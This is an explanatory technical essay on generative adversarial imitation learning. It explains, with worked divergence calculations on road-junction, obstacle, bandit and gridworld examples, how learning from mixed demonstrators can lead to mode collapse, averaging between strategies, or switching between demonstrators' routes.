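# Mode collapse and averaging in adversarial imitation from mixed demonstrators

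## How adversarial imitation works, and three ways it mishandles mixed demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of someone performing it. Engineers use it when good behaviour is easier to show than to score with a formula, as with driving in traffic. Adversarial imitation methods train two neural networks together, one that chooses actions and one that classifies actions as recorded or generated. Ideally, training continues until the classifier does no better than chance. This approach has worked well when all the recordings come from one competent source. The standard method can go wrong when they come from several people, or from one person who does the same job in several ways, because it doesn't represent who was acting or which way they chose.

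Suppose a car on a three-lane road is catching up with a slow lorry in the middle lane. The state, s, is the information available at one moment, which here is the car's speed and position, the distance to the lorry, and the traffic on either side. The action, a, is what the driver does with the wheel and pedals at that moment. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Here it might steer left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. A run is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A demonstration is a recorded run, and the demonstrator is the person or program that produced it. Many papers use the term "expert" instead, which implies that the demonstrator drives well.

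The simplest way to use such recordings is behaviour cloning, which adjusts the policy to make the recorded action more probable in each recorded state. It needs no simulator, but it trains only on states that the demonstrators visited. A small steering error can put the car in a state outside the recordings, where the next error is likely to be larger. Adversarial imitation lets the policy drive in a simulator during training and compares the result with the recordings, so the policy also gets feedback in the states that its own mistakes lead to. However, this requires a great deal of simulated driving.

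### The training loop of GAIL

Most later work builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, derived from earlier work on inferring a demonstrator's goals. GAIL's second network, the discriminator D(s,a), estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrations. One round of training goes as follows.

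1. Run the current policy in the simulator for several episodes and store the state-action pairs.
2. Label the demonstrators' pairs 1 and the policy's pairs 0, and train the discriminator to predict the label. Its loss is −log D(s,a) on a demonstrated pair and −log(1 − D(s,a)) on a generated one.
3. Turn the discriminator's output into a reward for the policy, r(s,a) = −log(1 − D(s,a)). With natural logarithms, a pair with D = 0.3 earns 0.36, and a pair with D = 0.9 earns 2.30.
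4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, that is, by making actions more probable if they led to more reward over the rest of the run. An action that earns little itself can still gain if it brings the car into states where demonstrated behaviour is within reach.
5. Go back to the first step with the new policy.

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, illustrates a round of training with discriminator scores. A demonstrated run scores 0.9 and a generated one 0.3. After the policy update, new runs score 0.7. The discriminator then trains on those runs, their score falls to 0.5, and the policy has to improve again. Santana also warns of a possible confusion when comparing papers, because Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels and their discriminator outputs high values for the learner. The formulas here follow the newer convention, in which a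 high D means "looks demonstrated".

Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder physics tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On a three-dimensional humanoid, it matched the demonstrator at every dataset size, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. Behaviour cloning did better on one task, Reacher, where it needed less data. These results are strong evidence that the method works, but only for the kind of demonstrations tested. Ho and Ermon produced the demonstrations for each task by training policies on that task's true cost function, so the data did not come from people with different habits.

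### What the loop minimises

The whole procedure is a contest over a single expression, which the discriminator's training pushes up and the policy's training pushes down:

E_demo[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

The first average is taken over the demonstrated pairs and the second over the policy's own pairs. H(π) measures how random the policy's choices are, and the weight λ sets how much that randomness counts. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task except Reacher.

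To say what the contest achieves, they use the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair:

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

Here t counts time steps, and γ, a number just below 1, gives later moments slightly less weight. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the values sum to 1, and ρ refers to this normalised version from here on. It is roughly what you would get by letting the policy drive for a thousand hours, splitting the recording into single moments, and counting the share that each state-action pair makes up. These shares show how common each moment is, but not which moments came from the same drive. Ho and Ermon rely on an older theorem that each possible occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one policy of the form π(a|s). Dividing ρ(s,a) by its sum over all actions in state s recovers that policy.

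Imitation then means bringing the learner's ρ_π close to the demonstrators' ρ_E, and "close" needs a definition. Three are in common use. Forward KL (for Kullback-Leibler) averages the log-ratio of the two distributions over what the demonstrators did. Reverse KL averages the opposite log-ratio over what the learner does. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with m, the halfway mixture of both. Suppose that at the lorry 90% of the demonstrated actions go left and 10% go right, while the learner is at 50/50:

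| Divergence | Formula, summed over all pairs (s,a) | Lorry example |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(ρ_E ‖ ρ_π) | Σ ρ_E log(ρ_E / ρ_π) | 0.37 |
| Reverse KL, KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) | Σ ρ_π log(ρ_π / ρ_E) | 0.51 |
| Jensen-Shannon, JS(ρ_E, ρ_π) | ½ KL(ρ_E ‖ m) + ½ KL(ρ_π ‖ m), with m = ½(ρ_E + ρ_π) | 0.10 |

All three divergences are zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise, but they differ in how large they can get. Forward KL is infinite if the demonstrators did something that the learner never does, and reverse KL is infinite if the learner does something that the demonstrators never did. Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) notes, cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69.

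GAIL's link to the last of these takes a few lines of algebra. Hold the policy fixed and look at one state-action pair. It contributes ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D) to the contest. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives the ideal discriminator:

D(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a))

If a pair makes up 3% of the demonstrations and 1% of the learner's driving, the ideal D is 0.75 and the reward 1.39. Once the learner does it just as often, D falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0.69. The policy therefore earns most for whatever it does too rarely compared with the demonstrators. Since ρ_E + ρ_π equals 2m, log D is log(ρ_E / m) − log 2, and log(1 − D) is log(ρ_π / m) − log 2. Averaging the first over the demonstrations and the second over the learner's driving, and adding the two, gives

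KL(ρ_E ‖ m) + KL(ρ_π ‖ m) − 2 log 2 = 2 JS(ρ_E, ρ_π) − 2 log 2

Ignoring the randomness term, a policy that trains against an ideal discriminator minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. The training objective reaches its lowest possible value, −log 4, only when the two measures are equal and D is ½ everywhere. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) proved this for programs that generate data, and Ho and Ermon extended it to behaviour. (Their definition omits the factors of ½, so their divergence is twice the one in the table.) Real training can stop well short of this minimum because it has a finite network, a finite set of recordings and only a few discriminator updates per round.

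Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, describe behaviour cloning in the same terms. It also minimises a forward KL, but only between the action probabilities in states that the demonstrators visited, and it ignores how often the learner reaches those states. Based on their experiments, Ghasemipour et al. attribute most of the advantage of adversarial methods to accounting for how often the learner reaches each state, and less to the choice of divergence.

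### Where the single demonstrator comes in

Ho and Ermon write π_E for "the expert policy", and this use of the singular is typical. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) calls the single expert the conventional setting and finds that most of the literature builds its dataset from one expert. A definition that allows several experts can still treat them as one. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) let the data come from any number of proficient agents, "collectively referred to as the expert".

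In the mathematics, the merging happens in one line. Let demonstrator k contribute a share w_k of the data (the mixture weight) and have occupancy measure ρ_k. GAIL's target is the pooled heap:

ρ_E(s,a) = Σ_k w_k ρ_k(s,a)

The discriminator receives state-action pairs from this pool without demonstrator labels. The policy receives only the current state, so it cannot condition on which demonstrator it followed earlier. Because the constraints that define valid occupancy measures are linear, a weighted average of valid measures is also valid, and by the theorem above exactly one policy produces it. In each state, that policy follows demonstrator k with probability proportional to w_k times the frequency with which k visits the state. It draws again at the next state, so it can switch between demonstrators along the way, and its overall driving need not resemble that of anyone in the data.

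How much this matters depends on what the state contains. Once the car is in the left lane beside the lorry, its position alone shows which manoeuvre is under way, and the policy can finish it. When two demonstrators pass through the same state and differ only in their habits or intentions, the state does not show which one the policy should imitate. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) points out that GAIL's objective does not reward separating the variations in the data. It gives the policy an extra input, a latent code, that can represent the strategy in use.

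### Collapse, averaging and switching

If half the demonstrators in the lorry example always pass on the left and half always pass on the right, the demonstrations contain two modes, meaning two distinct strategies.

Collapse means that the learner reproduces some modes and drops the others. For example, the car passes on the left every time. Each drive looks fine on its own, so an evaluator would have to watch many of them to notice that half of the demonstrated behaviour is missing.

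Averaging means that the learner takes actions between the modes, which no demonstrator took. If some demonstrators steer left around the lorry and others steer right, a learner that averages them drives straight into the back of it. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes the same crash for a racing driver and an obstacle. The learner in that paper draws its actions from a single bell curve of fixed width, which cannot cover both sides without covering the middle.

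Switching means that each action comes from some mode but one run mixes actions from several. If there is a second lorry a mile further on, the car might pass the first on the left and the second on the right, although every demonstrator kept to one side. Each action looks right on its own, so the fault is visible only over the whole drive. The literature has no settled term for this fault, so "switching" is a convenient label. Ke and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of divergences that includes the three above, the mismatch between state-action pairs is never larger than the mismatch between whole runs, and it can be smaller. Collapse and averaging both make ρ_π differ from ρ_E, so a perfect match between the two rules them out, but it does not rule out switching.

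Mixing counts as a failure only if the demonstrators were consistent. Li and colleagues observe that the same person may decide differently the second time they face the same situation, and a learner that imitates such a person should mix too.

Papers often call all of this "mode collapse". The term comes from work on image generators and similar programs, where it meant that the output covers only a few modes of the data, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) uses it in that sense for a policy that settles on a narrow subset of the demonstrated motions. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) does too, for simulated traffic in which every driver responds alike. The November 2025 survey by Chrysomallis and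 Chalkiadakis instead uses the term for a policy that "averages over diverse strategies" and produces behaviour that matches no demonstrator's. This is nearly the opposite of reproducing too little of the demonstrated behaviour, so a reader has to check which failure an experiment found.

### Differences of method, skill and aim

Whether a failure does harm depends on why the demonstrators differ. Li and colleagues mention expertise, habits and preferred strategies together, and Ke and colleagues list skill, preferences and "other latent factors". It helps to distinguish three kinds of difference.

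Demonstrators differ in method when they achieve the same goal equally well in different ways, like the drivers who pass on the left and on the right. Ke and colleagues argue that in many such tasks one mode is enough. Collapse does no harm if the goal is just to get past the lorry, but it ruins a simulation of how a town's drivers behave, because the simulated drivers all pass on the same side.

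Demonstrators differ in skill when they pursue the same goal with unequal success. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) notes that real datasets often come from several demonstrators of varying and unknown ability. It gives each demonstrator an expertise level and assumes that all of them mix the same optimal and suboptimal behaviours in different proportions. The learner's goal is then to match only the optimal part. Losing the novices' mode would be an improvement here, but there is no reason to expect GAIL to drop that mode in particular, because its discriminator measures resemblance to all the data, including the clumsy driving.

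Demonstrators differ in aim when they want different things. One driver wants to arrive early, and another wants to avoid waking a sleeping passenger. Each may drive perfectly by their own standard and badly by the other's. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer these aims. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe it as addressing "why" a demonstrator acts, where other imitation methods address "how". *Learning from Observation* (2025) points out that many reward functions can explain the same optimal policy, so the answer is rarely unique. A driver may pass on the left out of habit or to reach the next exit on that side, and the recording looks the same either way. When aims differ, collapse leaves some people's wishes out of the learned behaviour, and a discriminator that receives only states and actions cannot distinguish that loss from the harmless disappearance of a habit.

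## Two junctions: a perfect match that mixes two people's routes

An example with two road junctions shows how GAIL can match its demonstrations perfectly and still take routes that nobody drove. At the first junction, a driver can turn left or right. Both roads lead to the same second junction, where the driver chooses again. Half the demonstrators turn left both times (route LL) and half turn right both times (route RR). The state contains only the car's current position, so at the second junction it is the same whichever way the car came.

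If we count only the turns and ignore the discount γ, there are four state-action pairs, left or right at each junction, and each makes up a quarter of the demonstrations. A policy that turns left or right with probability ½ at each junction also produces each pair a quarter of the time, so ρ_π equals ρ_E and the ideal discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. This is the best possible result by GAIL's measure. No other policy of the form π(a|s) achieves it, because any other probability at either junction would change how often the pairs occur.

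But the policy chooses left or right with equal probability at each junction, independently of its earlier choice, so it takes each of the routes LL, LR, RL and RR a quarter of the time. Half its runs follow LR or RL, which no demonstrator drove.

The mismatch appears when the divergences compare whole routes. Each demonstrated route has probability ½ among the demonstrators and ¼ under the policy, so the forward KL is log 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The halfway mixture m assigns probability 3/8 to each of LL and RR and 1/8 to each of LR and RL. The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences from the demonstrators and the policy to m, which gives ½(0.288 + 0.144) = 0.216. The reverse KL is infinite because the policy takes routes that the demonstrators never took. The table adds a collapsed policy that always turns left.

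| Policy | What the divergence compares | Forward KL | Jensen-Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ at each junction | state-action pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ at each junction | whole routes | 0.693 | 0.216 | infinite |
| Always left | state-action pairs | infinite | 0.216 | 0.693 |
| Always left | whole routes | infinite | 0.216 | 0.693 |

Switching between demonstrators' routes and dropping half the demonstrators give the same Jensen-Shannon divergence over routes. Switching scores better under GAIL only because GAIL compares single state-action pairs. The problem gets worse as the drive gets longer. With n junctions, the matching policy follows a demonstrated route in a fraction 2^(1−n) of its runs, which is one run in 512 for ten junctions, yet the ideal discriminator still outputs ½.

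### Why a memoryless policy can always match

The example is not a special case. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, consider a "mixed policy", which picks one of several memoryless policies at the start of a run and follows it to the end. A pool of consistent demonstrators behaves in just this way. Their proof that a single memoryless policy can replace the mixture starts from a bookkeeping rule. Let x(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, let α(s) be the probability that a run starts in s, and let P(s|s′,a) be the probability that action a leads from s′ to s. Non-negative numbers x(s,a) are the visit counts of some memoryless policy exactly when every state satisfies

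Σ_a x(s,a) = α(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a} x(s′,a) P(s|s′,a)

In words, the visits to a state equal the runs that start there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. This is the linear constraint that lets one policy reproduce the pooled data. If demonstrator k has counts x_k and mixture weight w_k, that policy is

π(a|s) = Σ_k w_k x_k(s,a) / Σ_a Σ_k w_k x_k(s,a)

At the second junction this gives (½·1 + ½·0) / (½ + ½) = ½. Syed and colleagues wanted this conversion because they considered memoryless policies simpler to describe and more natural than mixtures. But the conversion removes the choice at the start of each run, which a learner needs to reproduce several people's habits without mixing them within a run.

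Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove the same for any policy whose actions depend on the history of the run, under mild conditions that always hold if γ is below 1. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) had already stated the discounted version, citing a 2012 paper by Feinberg and Rothblum. The 2022 paper's smallest example has one state, an action that leaves the state unchanged and an action that ends the run. One such case is a visitor who always knocks three times and then opens the door. Three in four of the visitor's actions are knocks, so without discounting the matching memoryless policy knocks with probability ¾ and opens the door with probability ¼. It knocks three times on average, but exactly three times in only 11% of runs, and it opens the door without knocking in 25%.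 So even a single demonstrator can cause the problem, if that person remembers something the state leaves out.

Laroche and colleagues also show that every run the original policy can produce keeps a non-zero probability under its memoryless match. An exact match can therefore add new routes and make the demonstrated ones rarer, but it can't eliminate any demonstrated route.

### How single steps hide the difference

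Ke and colleagues' theorem that pairs never differ by more than whole runs do holds for all f-divergences, which have the form D_f(p,q) = Σ q f(p/q) with a convex function f. The proof has two steps. Take a run τ, pick one of its time steps at random and note the state-action pair z. Given the run, each pair is equally likely to come up whoever produced the run, so adding z to the description leaves the divergence unchanged. Then discard the run and keep only z. This adds up the probabilities of all runs that contain z, and for a convex f, adding can only lower the divergence:

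Σ_i q_i f(p_i/q_i) ≥ q f(p/q), where p = Σ_i p_i and q = Σ_i q_i

A left turn at the second junction occurs on the routes LL and RL. The demonstrators take these routes with probabilities ½ and 0, and the learner takes them with probabilities ¼ and ¼. Both therefore turn left there with total probability ½, even though their probabilities for each route differ.

For forward KL, the gap between the divergence over whole runs and the divergence over single pairs is exactly Σ_z P(z) KL(P(τ|z) ‖ Q(τ|z)), where P is the demonstrators' distribution and Q is the learner's. It measures how differently one would reconstruct the whole run from a single pair z. If a demonstrator turned left at a junction, the route must have been LL, but if the learner did, the route is equally likely to have been LL or a mixed route. The KL term is therefore log 2 for every pair, which gives the 0.693 in the table.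 Ke and colleagues state the formula for all f-divergences, but their derivation needs a function that turns products into sums, which the logarithm does and most other choices of f don't.

This problem would not arise if the demonstrations came from one memoryless policy. Matching its state-action pairs would fix the action probabilities in every state it visits, and so the distribution of whole runs. Ke and colleagues model the demonstrator as such a policy, and one of their methods depends on that assumption. They show that the reverse KL between runs equals the run length times the average reverse KL between action choices in the states the learner visits. A learner could then estimate it by asking the demonstrator what to do in those states. The estimate fails with the two groups of drivers. At the second junction, half of them would answer "left" and half "right", exactly matching the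 coin-tossing policy, so the estimate would be zero although the true divergence is infinite.

### What switching preserves and what it destroys

A policy that matches the demonstrators' pairs also matches their average reward, provided that the reward is a sum over single pairs. For a reward r(s,a),

E[Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t)] = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a) r(s,a)

The right-hand side depends on the policy only through ρ, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same expected total reward for any r, known or unknown. Syed and colleagues use this fact to show that their memoryless policy earns as much as the mixture it replaces, and Laroche and colleagues extend the result to policies with memory.

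Driving time is a negative reward of this kind. Suppose the left-hand road takes 10 minutes after the first junction and 5 after the second, and the right-hand road takes 6 and 9. Every demonstrator arrives after 15 minutes. The learner takes 15 minutes on LL and RR, 19 on LR and 11 on RL, which also averages 15. The same holds for fuel and tolls, so an owner who cares only about the long-run average loses nothing when the learner switches roads.

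The spread of travel times over the whole run does change, though. A passenger whose train leaves in 16 minutes always catches it when a demonstrator drives, but misses it in one run out of four when the learner drives.

The loss is larger if the two turns have to fit together. Suppose the left-hand road after the first junction passes a depot with parcels for the houses on the left-hand road after the second, and the right-hand roads are paired in the same way. The demonstrators deliver every time and the learner delivers half the time. No reward for single turns can express this. LL and RR together contain the same four turns as LR and RL together, so any sum over turns would give both couples of routes the same total. Here the totals are two deliveries and none. (Whether the demonstrators' average reward is worth preserving when they want different things is a separate question, which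 a later section takes up.)

### Adding history to the state

If the state recorded which parcels the car was carrying, the second junction would be two different states, and GAIL could match the demonstrators without switching routes. Recording the previous turn has the same effect, so training then favours consistent routes. No demonstrator turned right after turning left, so for that pair the ideal discriminator outputs 0 and the reward is 0. A second left turn makes up a quarter of the demonstrated pairs and an eighth of the coin-tossing policy's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10.

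Both the policy and the discriminator need the extra input. If only the policy has a memory and the discriminator still receives single pairs, the discriminator outputs ½ for both a consistent driver and a coin-tosser, so training does not push the policy to use its memory. If only the discriminator receives whole routes, it can recognise LR and RL, but a memoryless policy that produces both LL and RR must also produce LR and RL. The lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence over routes that a memoryless policy can reach is 0.216, and the coin-tosser, always-left and always-right policies all reach it. A whole-route discriminator could therefore make the policy collapse onto one route instead of mixing the two drivers' routes. A latent code can also give the policy the missing memory.

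Giving the discriminator only the last k steps takes less compute. This design detects a switch if both turns fall within the window. If the simulator takes ten steps a second and the junctions are half a minute apart, k has to be about 300. A short history also doesn't guarantee success in practice. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the demonstrations were three kinds of circular path, and the state contained the last five positions. GAIL produced circles but failed to separate the three kinds.

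Action chunking, a technique from robotics, is a remedy that needs no memory. The policy outputs a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before it takes in a new observation. A policy that commits to "left, left" at the first junction can't switch at the second, but it also can't react to anything in between. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that long chunks help mainly because human demonstrators act on memories and preferences that the robot's current observation doesn't contain. They trained behaviour-cloning policies on demonstrations from programs with and without memory, giving the policies only the two latest camera frames. Carrying out one action at a time was generally best when the demonstrating program had no memory, but these policies needed longer chunks when it had one. Once policies received a long enough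 history, the advantage of long chunks disappeared and the most reactive policies did best.

This explanation is not settled, because Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that long chunks helped even with a memoryless demonstrator. Zeng and colleagues suspect that a small dataset or a demonstrator with a success rate of only about 70% produced that result. Their experiments don't include adversarial training, but they are relevant to GAIL because a state that omits the demonstrator's memory creates the same ambiguity for both methods.

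### What longer histories cost in data

Ten junctions allow 512 histories before the last turn, and the two groups of drivers demonstrate only two of them. After one wrong turn, the learner has a history that appears nowhere in the recordings. An ideal discriminator then outputs 0 for whatever the car does next, so a sensible recovery earns the same reward as a bad one. Real discriminators generalise from similar histories, but the recordings contain no data for checking whether they do so correctly.

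*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this lack of coverage as the main obstacle to giving robots a memory. In one of its simulated tasks, a robot enters a seven-digit password on buttons whose positions change between episodes, so it has to keep track of how many digits it has entered. The researchers added a training signal that rewarded the network for predicting this count. Predictions improved on new demonstrations, but on the robot's own runs their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had learned cues that held only while the robot behaved like its demonstrators.

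Their remedy keeps only a few decisive moments of the history, which a separate vision-language model picks out. On real robots, this gave success rates 70% higher than the best alternative. For the two junctions, the first turn alone would be enough. However, the method relies on someone knowing which events matter, and a demonstrator's habit may not show in any single event.

Discriminators over whole runs have a related problem. A thousand recorded drives of a thousand steps each contain a million state-action pairs but only a thousand complete runs, which a large network can memorise. Ke and colleagues chose to compare pairs because the number of possible runs grows exponentially with their length. Li and colleagues made a similar compromise in InfoGAIL, whose objective concerns whole runs. The network that predicts the latent code receives single pairs, because whole runs "would be too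 expensive".

### When the demonstrator knows something the learner doesn't

*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) lists the demonstrators' preferences as one reason to give a policy more history, but notes that performance often drops substantially as the history grows. One cause is that the policy learns to repeat its previous action.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) explain how this happens in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. In their model, each episode has a fixed context c that the demonstrator knows and the learner doesn't. Their simplest case is a choice between five levers, one of which is correct in each episode. The demonstrator usually pulls the correct one, and the learner gets a noisy signal after each pull of whether it was right. Under some settings, a learner trained only on recordings picks a lever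 at random and keeps pulling it, so even after 2,000 pulls it is right in only a fifth of episodes. A learner that accounts for the fact that its past pulls were its own, not the demonstrator's, matches the demonstrator whenever the signal carries any information.

The learners differ in how they use their own past actions. A learner trained on recordings treats every action in the history as the demonstrator's, and a demonstrator's action is good evidence about c. But the learner's own first pull was a guess, so it provides no evidence about c. The correct calculation uses only the signals that followed.

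Swamy and colleagues prove that, for methods that practise in the environment, such as GAIL, the learner's average reward approaches the demonstrator's if the history eventually reveals the context and the learner's matching error goes to zero. The corresponding bound for behaviour cloning adds up the errors from every time step, so early mistakes can have a permanent effect. In their simulated running tasks, which hid the target speed from the learner, a history of five steps made behaviour cloning worse but caused no sharp decline for DAgger, which asks the demonstrator for the right action in the states the learner reaches. They didn't test GAIL in these tasks, so the support for GAIL is theoretical.

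Later work relaxes the assumption of a fixed context. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) lets the context change during an episode, as when a driver changes their mind on the way, and recovers Swamy and colleagues' theoretical results as a special case. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) studies learners that have only noisy measurements of a persistent hidden factor, such as the demonstrator's beliefs. Sometimes the recordings don't contain enough information for imitation, for example if a driver reacts to car horns and the dataset is silent video. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm for determining when imitation is possible.

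The advice from the lever problem would be wrong at the two junctions. The learner has to find out which lever is correct, but neither turn is correct at a junction, because left or right is only a driver's preference. A learner that turns left by chance and treats that turn as a demonstrator's will conclude that it is imitating a left-turner and turn left again. Over many runs, this produces LL and RR in equal shares, as in the demonstrations. A learner that disregards its own first turn, as it should with the levers, remains undecided at the second junction and switches half the time. A learner should therefore repeat its own past choices when the hidden context determines only whose habits to follow, but not when it determines which action is right. It may be impossible to tell from the recorded actions alone which case applies.

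## An obstacle with two ways round: when the learner picks one and when it drives between

A driver passing an obstacle on the left or right chooses only once, so switching cannot occur. If half the demonstrators pass on each side, a memoryless policy can match them exactly by choosing each side half the time. A learner that draws its steering angle from a single bell curve cannot match them exactly, and may pass on one side only or drive into the obstacle.

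Suppose half the demonstrators steer 10 degrees left (−10) and half steer 10 degrees right (+10). Behaviour cloning places the centre μ of the bell curve where the recorded angles are most probable on average. For a curve of fixed width σ, the average log-probability is, up to a constant,

−½ · (μ + 10)²/(2σ²) − ½ · (μ − 10)²/(2σ²) = −(μ² + 100)/(2σ²)

This is highest at μ = 0, whatever the width, so the learner steers straight at the obstacle.

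The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimises, gives a different result if the learner's curve is narrow. Suppose the demonstrators vary by about a degree around each angle and the learner's curve is equally narrow. A curve centred on zero then overlaps with almost none of the demonstrations, and the divergence is close to its maximum of 0.693. A curve over the left-hand group matches half of them, and the divergence is 0.216, so this learner should pick a side. A wide curve is harder to judge because it covers both sides and the obstacle.

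### Is GAIL mode-seeking or mode-covering?

When an exact match is impossible, researchers call a divergence mode-covering if the best fit spreads over all the modes and the gaps between them, and mode-seeking if it sits on one mode. The standard examples are forward KL for mode-covering and reverse KL for mode-seeking. Researchers disagree about how to classify Jensen-Shannon.

Ghasemipour and colleagues describe GAIL's divergence, Jensen-Shannon, as more mode-seeking than the forward KL of behaviour cloning. Ke and colleagues group it with forward KL in their introduction and write that GAIL often interpolates between modes. Later in the paper they take the milder view that Jensen-Shannon can lead the learner either to pick a mode or to interpolate, depending on the task, the demonstrations and the starting point of training. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison.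 GAIL can be more mode-seeking than behaviour cloning and less so than a method that minimises reverse KL, and neither label is enough to predict what it will do at a particular obstacle.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also suggested that mode-seeking might explain why adversarial methods outperform behaviour cloning. They tested this by comparing adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which they classify as a reverse-KL method, with FAIRL, a variant they designed for forward KL. On a simulated four-legged robot with four demonstrated runs, AIRL scored 6,024, FAIRL 6,607 and behaviour cloning 82. Both adversarial methods far outperformed behaviour cloning, and they concluded that the results neither supported nor refuted their suggestion. The demonstrations for each task came from a trained policy, and they noted that a proper test would need demonstrations with several modes.

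In a separate experiment, a simulated point mass trained with reverse KL successfully matched a target distribution of positions with several modes. Mode-seeking describes the best match when the policy can't fit the target exactly, so a learner can still cover every mode if its policy is able to.

### A choice between three actions

Ke and colleagues reduce the problem to a bandit, which is a task with one state and one choice. It has three actions: a and b can stand for passing on the left and on the right, and c for hitting the obstacle. The demonstrators choose a and b equally often and never choose c. The learner is limited to three policies. Policy A always picks a, policy B always picks b, and policy M picks a, b and c with probabilities e, e and 1 − 2e. M corresponds to the wide bell curve, which can't cover both sides without also covering the middle.

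All the divergences can be worked out by hand. For policy A, the halfway mixture m assigns ¾ to a and ¼ to b, so

JS(A) = ½[½ log(½ / ¾) + ½ log(½ / ¼)] + ½ log(1 / ¾) = 0.216

For policy M, m assigns (1 + 2e)/4 to each of a and b and (1 − 2e)/2 to c, so

JS(M) = ½ log(2/(1 + 2e)) + ½[2e log(4e/(1 + 2e)) + (1 − 2e) log 2]

The forward KL of M is log(1/(2e)). Its reverse KL is infinite for any e below ½.

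| Policy | How often it picks c | Forward KL | Jensen-Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | never | infinite | 0.216 | 0.693 |
| M, e = 0.1 | 80% | 1.609 | 0.423 | infinite |
| M, e = 0.25 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.216 | infinite |
| M, e = 0.28 | 44% | 0.580 | 0.184 | infinite |
| M, e = 0.4 | 20% | 0.223 | 0.075 | infinite |

Forward KL is lower for M at every e above zero, and reverse KL is lower for A at every e below ½. Jensen-Shannon divergence is lower for A when e is below 0.25 and lower for M when e is above 0.25, where M hits the obstacle in fewer than half its runs. The policies tie at e = 0.25 because Jensen-Shannon is symmetric, so it penalizes A for leaving out half of what the demonstrators do as much as it penalizes M for hitting the obstacle in half its runs, which the demonstrators never do.

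Ke and colleagues used e = 0.28 as their default and calculated the exact divergence of every available policy. A had the lowest reverse KL, while M had the lowest forward KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence. By Jensen-Shannon, GAIL's measure, a policy that crashes 44% of the time imitates the demonstrators better than one that always passes safely on the left. At e = 0.2, A would have had the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence, and GAIL would have counted as mode-seeking. Ke and colleagues also varied e and found that Jensen-Shannon fell between forward and reverse KL.

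The set of available policies matters as much as e. If the learner could also use a policy that tosses a coin between a and b, that policy would score zero on all three measures, so the learner would choose it under any of them. With only A and B available, the learner could not hit the obstacle under any divergence.

### The gridworld, and training by gradient

Ke and colleagues repeated the exact calculation on a three-by-three grid, where the demonstrators go round an undesirable centre square on one side or the other. The learner chooses one direction (up, right, down or left) in each square, and random errors affect both its control and its movement. The policy with the lowest reverse KL goes right and follows one of the demonstrated routes. The policies with the lowest forward KL and the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence both go up, between the two routes.

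This result also depends on the policy class, since the learner must pick one direction per square and only the random errors vary its route. A policy that could randomise its first move would match the demonstrators much more closely, because its position after that move would show which way round it was going.

A real learner can't list every policy and has to estimate the divergence from samples. Ke and colleagues explain how this can go wrong even if the probabilities of the sampled actions are known exactly. Suppose the learner follows policy A and estimates each divergence by averaging over its own actions. Every sample is a, so the neglected action b never enters the average. The forward KL estimate is then −0.35, although the true value is infinite, and the Jensen-Shannon estimate is 0.04 instead of 0.216. Only the reverse KL estimate is correct, at 0.693, because reverse KL is defined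 as an average over the learner's actions. GAIL's discriminator also trains on demonstrated samples, so it receives examples of b. Even so, when Ke and colleagues estimated divergences from samples, the policies that scored best under forward KL and Jensen-Shannon often had much higher true divergences.

They then trained policies step by step with policy gradients, the usual method in adversarial imitation. In the bandit, a single adjustable number determined all three action probabilities, so the learner could not raise a and b independently of c. In both tasks, training ended on one mode with reverse KL but not with the other two divergences. This agrees with the exact calculation, though the policies were very small.

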